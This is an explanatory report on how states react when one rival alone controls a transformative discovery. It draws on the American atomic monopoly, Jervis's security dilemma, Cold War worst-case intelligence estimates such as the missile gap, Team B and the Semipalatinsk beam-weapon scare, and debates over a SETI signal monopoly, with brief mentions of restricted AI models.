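# When One State Alone Controls a Transformative Discovery: Suspicion, Worst-Case Analysis and Arms Races

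## What it means for one state to control a discovery, and why others fear it

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government kept their number secret from almost everyone, including most of the legislators who funded them. In a 1949 speech Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, high-ranking officers and a few others knew, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). A foreign government without a spy inside the programme had less information than McMahon did.

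When one state alone controls access to a discovery that might change the balance of power, other states have to judge the discovery without being able to examine it. The American atomic monopoly is the fullest historical case of this problem. In this report, the holder is the state that controls access, and an excluded state is any state that cannot examine or use the discovery. The holder has a monopoly of access when it alone decides who may study or use the discovery, whether or not the discovery has led to a weapon yet. The same problem would arise if only one state could receive a message from an extraterrestrial civilisation, and the restriction of American AI models in 2026 raised a version of it.

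The dates of the atomic case are simple. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. Talks at the United Nations on international control of atomic energy opened in June 1946 with an American proposal, the Baruch Plan, and by the end of that year Washington and Moscow had failed to agree. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The size of the American arsenal was secret at the time. Historians had some of the numbers in print by the early 1980s, and in 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released official figures for the early years, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) records. The Department of Energy (1993) gave this count:

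| Year | Bombs in stockpile | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |

*Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 warheads for the same years, more than double the official number in 1947 and 1948. The official series is probably more reliable because it comes from the department that inherited the bomb programme. By that series, a foreign planner who assumed the United States had fifty bombs would have overestimated by a factor of nearly four in 1947 but been exactly right in 1948.

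### Possession, production and study

"Monopoly" can mean that one state alone possesses a weapon, that it alone can make the weapon, or that it alone can study a discovery that might lead to one. People confuse these meanings, but an excluded state has good reason to distinguish them.

Possession is the easiest form of control to describe, because bombs are objects that a holder could in principle count in front of an inspector, hand over or take apart. The ability to produce bombs matters more. If President Truman had dismantled all thirteen bombs in the 1947 stockpile, the United States would still have been the only state with the plants, material and trained people to build others, and in the next two years it built 166. The political scientist Robert Jervis traces the Soviet fear to this ability. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), he asks how Stalin, of all people, could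 have felt secure when the capitalists knew how to build nuclear bombs and the Communists did not.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was weakest over study of the underlying physics. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence for nuclear fission in Germany in January 1939, and physicists elsewhere, including in the Soviet Union, soon took it up. In August 1945 the American government issued the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb. Soviet physicists therefore knew what kind of weapon the bomb was and the physics behind it, but they lacked the fissile material, the engineering and the test results. Outsiders could know far less about an object held in one state's laboratory, or a signal that only one state's telescopes can detect.

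When one state controls the study of a discovery, outsiders do not know what the discovery can do. Everyone could see from Hiroshima roughly what one atomic bomb did to a city. If a discovery has produced no weapon, foreign analysts have no comparable evidence, and they may not even know which quantity to estimate.

The state that controls a discovery may not know how much it matters either. After the Soviet atomic test, American officials and scientists argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody had yet shown to work. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the country, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. These were some of the best-informed people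 in the world on the subject, and a spy who copied all their papers would still not have learned which side was right.

Neither side knows how long the monopoly will last, because each knows how far its own programme has got but not how far the other's has. The length matters because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a new government may have different aims. An excluded state therefore has to judge both the holder's present government and any that may follow before the monopoly ends.

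### How one state's safety becomes another's danger

The standard explanation for why states in this position fear each other is the security dilemma. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950), which first described it, appeared a few months after the Soviet atomic test and treated the plight of an "atom bomb-blessed" world as the extreme form of a very old problem. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them fear attack and domination, so each acquires more power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power, even if none of them wants conquest.

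The British historian Herbert Butterfield had a very similar idea at about the same time, in *History and Human Relations* (1951). According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen and diplomats would overcome the mutual suspicion behind the dilemma. If he was right, no inspection or assurance would have done much good. Jervis was less pessimistic, and much of his 1978 article is about why, given the dilemma, "we are not all dead".

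Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. He contrasts this with private life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain between the wars needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do so could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. The prime minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, and he may well have meant it, but the navy had those capabilities whatever his intentions. When each side reads the other's defensive steps as hostile and responds to them, they enter a spiral. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article, treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of Jervis's "spiral model". On this view, two states that want only security can end up competing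 even if neither reasons badly.

Rousseau's stag hunt, which Jervis borrows, shows most clearly how states with the same goal can fail to reach it. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet one who doesn't trust the others to cooperate will chase the rabbit. In the arms version, each state would most like neither to arm, then to arm alone, then for both to arm, and last to be the only one unarmed.

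Some algebra shows how much trust restraint then takes. Write *R*, *T*, *P* and *S* for the values of those four outcomes in that order, and *p* for the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint pays when *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*P* − *S*) / [(*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)].

With illustrative payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If *S*, the payoff for being caught unarmed, falls from 1 to −8 and the others stay the same, the required probability rises to 10/11, or about 91%, even though neither side has become greedier. Jervis argues that fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else, and that a state no surprise can destroy can wait to see what the other does. A state excluded from a discovery it has not examined cannot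 put a number on *S*.

A state that alone controls a discovery can feel secure and have no hostile intentions, yet still give its neighbours reason to arm. Jervis argues that a state made invulnerable by its superior strength is in a position to exploit others, and that if a breakdown in relations would do it little harm, the others have little leverage over its behaviour.

### Two things an outsider would need to know

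Jervis thinks the strength of the dilemma varies, and that it depends heavily on two things.

One factor is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis splits this into whether a dollar of defence offsets a dollar of attack and whether, with the forces now in place, it is better to strike first or absorb the blow. The first question mostly governs arms races. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step is smaller again, and the race slows. The second matters in crises, when even a government that wants peace will feel pressure to strike if striking first wins.

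The other is whether an observer can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. Fortifications cannot cross a border, so others can see that a state relying on fixed defences is not planning an invasion. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, an aggressor has to build recognisably offensive weapons before it attacks, and governments can agree to ban those weapons. Many people have doubted that the difference is ever visible. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 needed anti-aircraft missiles, which are usually considered defensive. Jervis accepts that many cases are unclear but thinks some are clear.

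Combining the two gives his four worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observers cannot tell offence from defence | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states can often find compatible policies |
| Observers can tell offence from defence | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

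An excluded state does not know which of these boxes an unexamined discovery will put it in, and states have often guessed wrong even about weapons that everyone owned. Before 1914 European leaders concluded from Bismarck's quick victories that attackers win. They tied themselves into lasting alliances, reacted sharply to each other's arms budgets, and believed that whoever moved first could gain an insurmountable lead. Then trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that Europe in the 1900s would have been in the doubly stable box if its leaders had understood the technology they had. An excluded state has less to go on than those leaders did, because it cannot test a discovery held in another state's laboratory, while every major army could test a machine gun.

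A monopoly can also change whether a discovery favours attack or defence. Jervis argues that once two rivals both have nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, attack makes no sense because the attacker would suffer destruction in return, and the effect is the same as if defence had the advantage. This was not the case in 1947, when the United States had thirteen bombs and the Soviet Union had none. To place a new discovery in Jervis's table, an excluded state would have to know what the discovery does, who else will have it, and when.

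Telling offence from defence is if anything harder, because at the research stage they may be the same activity. Jervis gives the example of submarines. Submarine-launched missiles serve mainly for retaliation, so a state that wanted to look peaceful could give up research into hunting the other side's submarines, but it may need that research to find out whether its own are safe. Likewise, a holder who studies a discovery to guard against it will look, from outside, much like one who studies it to use it. Secrecy makes this worse. Jervis notes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, so a rival may take concealment as a sign of such a weapon, although the holder also has the innocent motive of preventing others from copying the discovery. AI also "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about the balance of power (Rendall,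 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

None of this obliges an excluded state to expect the worst, since the discovery may be harmless, and many discoveries come to nothing. But the asymmetry in the formula above gives it a reason to, because a state that arms against a harmless discovery wastes money, while one that ignores a dangerous discovery may be unable to correct its mistake.

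### Fear or ambition

All of this assumes that states would be content to be left alone. The rival view is that they want more than that and quarrel because their aims are incompatible, so a state without the discovery may be right to fear the one that controls it. Historians who take this view of the Cold War disagree about whose ambitions caused the conflict. The "orthodox" school blames an ideologically driven Soviet Union, while the "revisionists" blame American ideology and the needs of American capitalism.

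The two views recommend opposite policies, so it matters which is right. If fear is the cause, restraint, openness and reassurance should calm things down. If ambition is the cause, those same policies give an aggressor an advantage. Jervis sets out what we should find in the historical record if the security dilemma drove the conflict. Both governments should have been preoccupied with defence. They should have regretted the conflict and looked for ways to ease it, and hesitated to do so mainly because the other side might mistake reasonableness for weakness. They should have passed up chances to expand unless their own security seemed to demand it. And fear of being cheated, more than the dispute itself, should have been the main obstacle to a settlement.

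A state's behaviour rarely shows whether its motives are offensive or defensive, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Jervis's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which at first looks like a case of mutual fear. More recent scholarship suggests that Khrushchev wanted the missiles partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which is an offensive motive. But he cared so much about West Berlin partly because he wanted to keep West Germany without nuclear weapons and prop up East Germany, which are defensive aims. Jervis turns to the archives because the motive can look offensive or defensive depending on how far back the reasons are traced.

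Jervis's findings went largely against the security dilemma, the theory he had done most to develop. Soviet archives had yielded no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, and he thinks the arms competition from the mid-1960s may well have been a true security dilemma, with both governments afraid of falling behind. But Stalin took opportunities to expand in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea, and showed restraint mostly where he expected strong Western resistance. He also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter that the Soviet side would answer Western concessions with further demands, which is direct testimony for the rival view. The American government would gladly have kept the world as it was, but its first official statement of Cold War aims called for reducing Soviet power. Jervis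 concludes that the root of the conflict was at best a clash of social systems, with elements of the security dilemma.

Jervis allows for an intermediate case, the "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but neither can do anything to make the other feel safe. The American atomic monopoly looks close to this from the Soviet side. Jervis writes that the United States could have done more to ease Soviet fears, but he finds it hard to imagine any reasonable effort that would have persuaded Moscow to do without the bomb.

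There are reasons to be cautious about that verdict. Stalin saw rivals as mortal threats throughout his life and would probably have feared a much less dangerous discovery too, so his behavior is a poor guide to how a state with a calmer leader would react to being excluded. Nobody made Moscow an offer, so the archives cannot settle how it would have answered one.

A government facing a rival's current monopoly cannot read that rival's archives, so it has to ask a cruder question, such as whether the rival is acquiring more than it needs for its own protection. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler's arms were for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted further arms for. The question led to the right answer because Chamberlain had a fair idea of what German armaments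 could do and how much of them defence required. Jervis warns that this inference is often wrong, since states underestimate how threatening they look and take a frightened response as proof of aggression. When only the holder can study a discovery, other states cannot answer Chamberlain's question, because they cannot tell how much is enough for defence.

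## How states judge a discovery they cannot examine

A government that cannot answer Chamberlain's question still has to decide what to build and whom to fear, so it asks its intelligence analysts for an estimate. When they lack good evidence, they often give it a worst case. Worst-case analysis means planning on the most dangerous possibility that nobody can rule out, even if something milder is more likely. Honest analysts and sensible ministers can plan this way, and sometimes they are right to.

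The fullest record of how states make such judgments is American, because Washington has declassified many of its Cold War estimates of the Soviet Union. Some of these concerned supposed Soviet breakthroughs that Americans could not inspect. Others concerned how soon the United States would lose its atomic monopoly. Analysts had to judge work inside a closed country from photographs, intercepted letters and rumours. Chinese analysts faced a similar problem in 2026, when they had to assess Mythos, an American AI model they could not use.

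### How a best guess becomes a worst case

Analysts can photograph a missile factory but not a leader's plans, so they tend to judge a rival by what it could do rather than what it means to do. Jervis found behaviour a poor guide to motives, and *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, an article in the journal *International Security*, casts the same doubt on a state's domestic character. American doctrine was less pessimistic. According to *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, an article on how officers should prepare such estimates, analysts should set out what the enemy can do and, where the information allows, how likely each course of action is. Information about a secretive rival often doesn't allow this, so the commander gets a list of dangers without knowing how likely each one is.

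Raymond Garthoff, who worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s, recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that almost all the effort of collection and analysis went to Soviet capabilities, and that analysts more often assumed Soviet intentions than examined them. Between 1946 and 1952 they wrote one series of papers on whether Moscow meant to start a war and a parallel series on what its forces could do in one. The capability papers usually described an attack eighteen months to two years away, an interval that did not shrink as time passed, and left out how likely the attack was. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo notes that disputes over Soviet capabilities dominated the American debate on the Soviet threat throughout the Cold War.

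An analyst who already believes that a rival is building something will try to explain the lack of evidence, and secrecy is an easy explanation. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing its new intercontinental missiles for a long period. Analysts in the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had unsolved problems. Air Force analysts concluded that it had none and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it fast. This was during the "missile gap" scare, when American analysts estimated that Moscow had a large and growing lead. In December 1957 the agencies jointly forecast 100 Soviet missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Satellite photographs eventually showed that there were four in 1961.

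Analysts also have more to fear from guessing too low than from guessing too high. Garthoff says they regarded an overestimate as no worse than buying too much insurance. Nobody asked policymakers directly whether they wanted to prepare for the most likely threat or the worst one, so analysts sometimes made the choice themselves and hedged towards the worst, encouraged by their colleagues and superiors. In April 1950 the CIA judged that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviet leaders to attack. The State Department's intelligence bureau and all the military intelligence offices dissented, and two months later the CIA gave way. Later that year the government closed the CIA office that had failed to foresee the first Soviet atomic test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) names that failure as the main specific complaint against the office.

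### How far to shade an estimate

An analyst with these incentives can calculate how far above her best guess to go. Suppose she must report a single figure for a rival's lead, in months. If the true lead is longer than she reports, each month of shortfall costs *U*. If it is shorter, each month of excess costs *O*. Let *F* be the probability, on her own beliefs, that the true lead is below the figure she reports. If she raises the figure slightly, she saves *U* for each added month when the truth lies above it, and she loses *O* when the truth lies below it. Raising it pays as long as *U*(1 − *F*) is greater than *OF*. She should therefore stop where the two are equal, which is at

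*F* = *U* / (*U* + *O*).

The best figure to report is the *U*/(*U* + *O*) quantile of her beliefs, the number she thinks has that probability of being high enough. If the two errors are equally bad, this is the median.

Suppose an analyst thinks the rival's lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 months, and that each month of underestimate does nine times as much harm as a month of overestimate. The report with the least expected harm is 9/(9 + 1), or nine-tenths, of the way from 0 to 24, which is 21.6 months. Her middle estimate is 12. If one month of overestimate does 1 unit of harm, reporting 12 has an expected harm of 30 units and reporting 21.6 has an expected harm of 10.8. Correct reasoning therefore leads her to overstate the lead nine times out of ten, and by 9.6 months on average over all cases.

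The analyst's figure of 21.6 months can mislead a reader who takes it for her best estimate. A minister who reads it as the middle of a range starting at zero will think the lead could be as long as 43.2 months. If he then hedges by the same nine-to-one ratio, he will plan for 38.9 months, although his analyst is sure that the lead is no longer than 24. The ratio itself may also be wrong. *U* and *O* should measure harm to the country, but an analyst who has seen an office closed may use the harm to her career. If the ratio for the country is two to one, she should report 16 months.

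Worst-case assumptions also compound. An estimate of an unfamiliar weapon usually depends on several things being true at once, for instance that the rival has solved the physics and can build, power and aim the device. Suppose an analyst makes an assumption about each of these four that is so pessimistic it has only a one-in-ten chance of being true. Each assumption looks prudent on its own, but if the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is one in 10,000, far below the one-in-ten risk the analyst meant to guard against.

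The chance that all four assumptions are true depends on whether they are independent. A rival with brilliant physicists probably has good engineers too. If the first assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being true, and each of the other three has an even chance once it is, the chance of all four is one in 80. Anyone defending a chain of worst cases therefore has to explain why one assumption makes the next more likely.

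### Team B and the submarines

By the mid-1970s critics could fairly complain that official estimates, which had overstated Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, had since understated them. In 1964 analysts forecast between 400 and 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the true figure was 1,371. Even the Air Force, which usually guessed highest, had forecast only 600 to 900. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let a panel of outsiders see the same secret material as the official analysts and write a rival estimate in at most twelve weeks. The panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), openly states that its members were chosen for their "more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

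Team B examined how well the Soviet Union could find American missile submarines. An enemy that could not find these submarines could not destroy them in a surprise attack. Navies normally find submarines by sound. Non-acoustic detection means any other method, such as looking for magnetic disturbances, the submarine's wake, or traces visible to radar or lasers. According to the official 1975 estimate, the Soviet Union had little potential to solve the problem of detecting and tracking submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

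Team B reasoned that Moscow badly wanted to neutralise these submarines, had committed to non-acoustic research in the mid-1960s, and had greatly increased its spending since. Americans had done little such research and did not fully understand the technologies. Given all this, Team B found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems and would deploy more in the next few years.

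This is a bad inference. Suppose an analyst starts with a one-in-five chance that the Soviet Union has deployed such a system, and thinks American intelligence would miss it half the time. If she then sees no sign of one, the probability should fall to one in nine. If the Soviet Union could hide the system perfectly, the probability would stay at one in five. Finding nothing cannot raise the probability, because a search is never more likely to find nothing when the system exists than when it doesn't.

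Silence can be informative when it replaces open discussion. Soviet scientists stopped discussing their work on atomic energy openly when the Second World War began, and by the late 1940s their silence did conceal a bomb programme. Team B could not point to any such change, and it complained that American intelligence was not equipped to understand the plentiful evidence of Soviet research. One would also expect large spending on a problem if it was very hard.

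Team B had a better case when it criticized the official forecast as too confident. It could fairly say that the chance of Soviet success within ten years was not zero, although the forecast's phrase "little potential" hardly meant zero. It also sensibly called for neutral scientists to review the evidence thoroughly. Garthoff writes that the submarine threat did not arise. He finds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that its corrections on specific points always made the danger look greater. For example, Team B expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It described a relentless military build-up at about the time that Soviet leaders slowed the growth of their spending.

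Garthoff had helped to produce the kind of estimate that Team B attacked, so he is not a neutral judge. Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, argues in *From the Archives* (2025) that the panel exposed real faults, including mirror-imaging (assuming that a rival thinks as one does oneself) and the habit of looking at each weapons programme in isolation.

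Garthoff's own account supports the charge of mirror-imaging. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach America, and in 1960 they thought that 250 launchers for medium-range missiles would satisfy Moscow. The Soviet Union built 709, because it had hostile forces near its borders. Assessing programmes together rather than in isolation is riskier than Team B allowed, because adding up several programmes of uncertain worth is how an analyst ends up combining worst cases.

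### The beam weapon at Semipalatinsk

Another alarm of the 1970s began with satellite photographs of a large, strange installation about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, became convinced it was for developing a particle-beam weapon, which would destroy missile warheads in flight with a stream of charged particles. He briefed Team B, which wrote that the scale of Soviet work on beams and lasers was hard to overestimate. Keegan retired in January 1977 and took his case to the public. In May the trade journal *Aviation Week* reported that a Soviet breakthrough might soon neutralise the entire American ballistic missile force.

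Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, compared these claims with what visitors learned when they toured the site in September 1992. The site was a test station for nuclear rocket engines, which get their thrust from hydrogen heated by a reactor.

| What Americans observed | How believers in the beam weapon explained it | What it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A building 700 feet long, with very thick concrete walls | It held a particle accelerator and its power supply | The reactor test building, large enough to service three reactors |
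| Steel segments for spheres about 18 metres across, and chambers cut into granite | The spheres stored energy from nuclear explosions or generators | Underground tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | It served the pumps for the beam tubes | Hydrogen on its way to the tanks |
| Five rings of sensors around the site | They tracked the beam or measured its impact | Monitors for radiation from open-air engine tests |
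| Large hydrogen flames | Energy released during weapon tests | Exhaust from the rocket reactors |

All five clues were real, and a nuclear rocket would explain them all, while the beam weapon needed a separate story for each. Yet Pike finds no sign that anyone on the American side suggested one. The United States had ended its own nuclear rocket programme before the Soviet tests began, Moscow had not announced one, and such a rocket had no obvious mission. Analysts at first thought the sensors tracked clouds of hydrogen gas, which was close to the truth, but some dropped the idea because the layout was so precise. Soviet engineers also timed their reactor tests for periods when American photographic satellites would not see them. An analyst could have correctly inferred from this secrecy that they were hiding something but wrongly assumed it was a weapon.

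Most of the government did not believe Keegan. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said neither he nor any technically qualified person he knew thought the claim had any foundation, and the CIA also rejected it. So did Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency who had been a member of Team B only months earlier. One worst-case analysis might be right, Graham said, but "something that depends on a whole group of them never is." He was right that each added worst-case assumption makes the conclusion less likely, but "never" is too strong because these assumptions were not independent. If there had been an accelerator at Semipalatinsk, equipment to store energy for it would have been quite likely.

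The alarm influenced American research even though the officials in charge rejected it. Pike credits it with the political push for a large expansion of work on beam and laser weapons, including a chemical laser project begun in 1978 and a targeting system begun in 1979. This work later fed into the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. Americans had worried about a Soviet lead in a weapon that did not exist, as some had worried a few years earlier about a Soviet lead in polywater, a supposed new form of water. Pike adds that they were not entirely wrong about Semipalatinsk, since Soviet scientists had used one of the reactors there to test ideas for a reactor-powered laser. He also could not match the dates of some tests that Americans reported with the Soviet account.

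### The bomb that came early

The best argument for worst-case analysis is the American attempt to predict the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb. Steury has traced the analysts' estimates from 1946 onwards, and the last one listed came out five days before the Soviet test.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date allowed | Most probable date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
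| June 1947 | January 1950, as a worst case | None given |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

As Steury observes, the estimates became more precise but less accurate with more analysis. Some people outside the agencies were further off. According to War on the Rocks, an online journal on strategy, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years, and President Truman thought that it would never succeed. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which Truman received that July, described a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, found that CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953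 as the most probable date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only a few months. That was roughly true of the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, but Senator McMahon then read out the most probable date, mid-1953.

The analysts were wrong mainly about uranium. They trusted prewar geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and they expected export controls to slow it further. They also based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists had spies inside that project and, unlike the Americans, already knew that a bomb could be made.

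Good evidence contradicted the low uranium figure. From late 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported shipments to the Soviet Union of very pure calcium, which producers could use to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was sending 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's figures. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but they concluded that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium to run them.

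A worst-case estimate protects a government only against the errors its analysts have thought of. In June 1947 the analysts produced such an estimate for the Soviet bomb. They assumed that the Soviet Union had reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, with one very small reactor, and would now go as fast as the Americans had. The American project took 31 months from that stage to its first test, which put the earliest Soviet test in January 1950. The Soviet test came four months before this "absolute lower limit". The analysts had been pessimistic about Soviet speed but had kept their best guess about Soviet uranium, which turned out to be badly wrong.

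The defence still has force, because if Washington had planned on the earliest date in the July 1948 memorandum, it would have been wrong by ten months instead of nearly four years. But the shock of the 1949 Soviet test then led analysts to overestimate the Soviet arsenal. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs it could use against the United States, but Garthoff writes that the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons at the time. Burr estimates that they had a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951.

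### When it makes sense to plan for the worst

The formula for shading an estimate assumes that the rival's lead is fixed, whatever anyone says about it. Garthoff thinks that American analysts, with rare exceptions, made much the same assumption about the Soviet threat. They hardly considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a response to American ones, so that an inflated estimate could help create the danger it described. Between 1963 and 1967 the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers to its forces. In the next five years the Soviet Union added 1,050, an increase that Team B and others called unprecedented. The first build-up may not have caused the second, because Moscow may have wanted parity anyway, but the sequence suggests that overestimating can do more harm than producing some surplus weapons. If the analyst in the earlier example raises *O* from 1 to 3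 to account for the risk of a spiral, her figure falls from 21.6 months to 18.

Preparing for the worst case may also leave a state poorly prepared for smaller threats. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), a conference paper on errors that Garthoff had identified in 1978, notes that weapons and policies designed for the worst case may be ineffective against a lesser danger or do serious harm.

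The analyst in the example knew that the lead could not exceed 24 months, but a state excluded from a discovery usually knows of no such limit. Suppose a colleague of hers also expects an average lead of 12 months but thinks there is no maximum, only that longer leads become steadily less likely (an exponential distribution). If underestimating the lead is nine times as bad as overestimating it, he should report 27.6 months, compared with her 21.6. If it is 99 times as bad, he should report 55.3 months and she should report 23.8. They have the same average and the same evidence, but their answers now differ by a factor of more than two because they make different assumptions about extreme cases. As the stakes rise, the estimate depends more on these assumptions, and evidence can do less to settle it.

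A government in this position does better with precautions that are useful over a wide range of estimates and don't alarm the rival. The American system for detecting foreign atomic tests was one such precaution. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted it to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", although intelligence analysts thought a Soviet test was years away. In 1947 General Eisenhower gave the job to the Army Air Force, and by the spring of 1949 aircraft with special filters were flying regular routes to collect radioactive dust. On 3 September one of them collected traces of the Soviet explosion on a flight from Japan to Alaska. The Soviet leaders had not known about the system, so it could not have provoked them, and the flights would have been just as useful if the Soviet test had come in 1953.

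## Fear of a monopoly that does not exist

The Americans who believed in a Soviet beam weapon were wrong about what their rival had built. A government can also be wrong about who controls a discovery. It may believe that only its rival can study something when many countries could, or when the thing doesn't exist. Either way, it will spy, spend and arm much as it would against a real monopoly, because it acts on what it believes.

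The most developed argument about fear of a nonexistent monopoly concerns a signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation, which nobody has detected. The polywater scare of the late 1960s is a real example.

### A message that one country might keep

Astronomers have listened for alien radio signals since 1960 as part of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (*Space Policy*, 2020), Kenneth Wisian, a geophysicist and retired Air Force major general, and John Traphagan, an anthropologist, argued that a successful search could be dangerous because of what governments on Earth would do next. People who worry about contact mostly worry about the aliens and whether sending messages to them is wise, and see less risk in listening.

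Wisian and Traphagan argued that a civilisation able to signal across interstellar space is almost certainly much older than ours, so scientific knowledge that is trivial to it might let one country dominate the rest. Receiving and answering the signal would take a major radio observatory, and the world has around a dozen. A state can guard, seize or destroy that many sites. Wisian (2020), in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, a shorter version for general readers, observed that the United States and its allies chose far more than a dozen targets in Iraq during the Gulf Wars. A great power might therefore think a monopoly on the conversation both very valuable and achievable. Wisian and Traphagan expected international law to restrain it only weakly, and a protocol written by scientists not at all. Violent espionage or proxy wars might follow, and perhaps a war between great powers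 over information.

They recommended that observatories build relationships with the police, guard their perimeters and protect scientists and their families. They also wanted SETI researchers to study security at nuclear plants and biological weapons laboratories. Wisian's shorter version focused instead on his proposals for binding treaties, which he called a long shot, and for observatories that several countries would run together, with a data feed to every partner that none of them could cut off.

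One reader commented under Wisian's essay that destroying a rival's observatory would be an act of war, and that great powers tolerate each other's spy satellites for this reason. This is a fair objection to the most violent version of the scenario, but a weaker one to spying and sabotage, which great powers have often risked.

### Nine conditions

Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, also written for *Space Policy*, replied that the scenario is possible but very narrow. Jason Wright is an astronomer, Chelsea Haramia a philosopher and Gabriel Swiney a lawyer who advised NASA on policy. They counted nine things that would all have to be true:

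1. The signal comes from one of the nearest stars.
2. Its senders mean it to communicate something.
3. Humans can understand it.
4. It contains a lot of information.
5. It is strong enough to carry that much information.
6. It is weak enough that only the largest telescopes can receive it.
7. A few exchanges are enough to learn new physics from it.
8. The new physics leads to a technology that lets its owner dominate others.
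9. The new physics is simple enough for humans to understand and use quickly.

If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all nine would hold about 13% of the time. At 50% each, the chance would be one in 512. Wright and colleagues gave no probabilities, and nobody has a sound basis for any. Some conditions tend to hold together, since a sender who wanted an audience would try to be both intelligible and informative. The fifth and sixth conflict, because a signal strong enough to carry a library's worth of information is usually strong enough for more than a dozen telescopes to detect.

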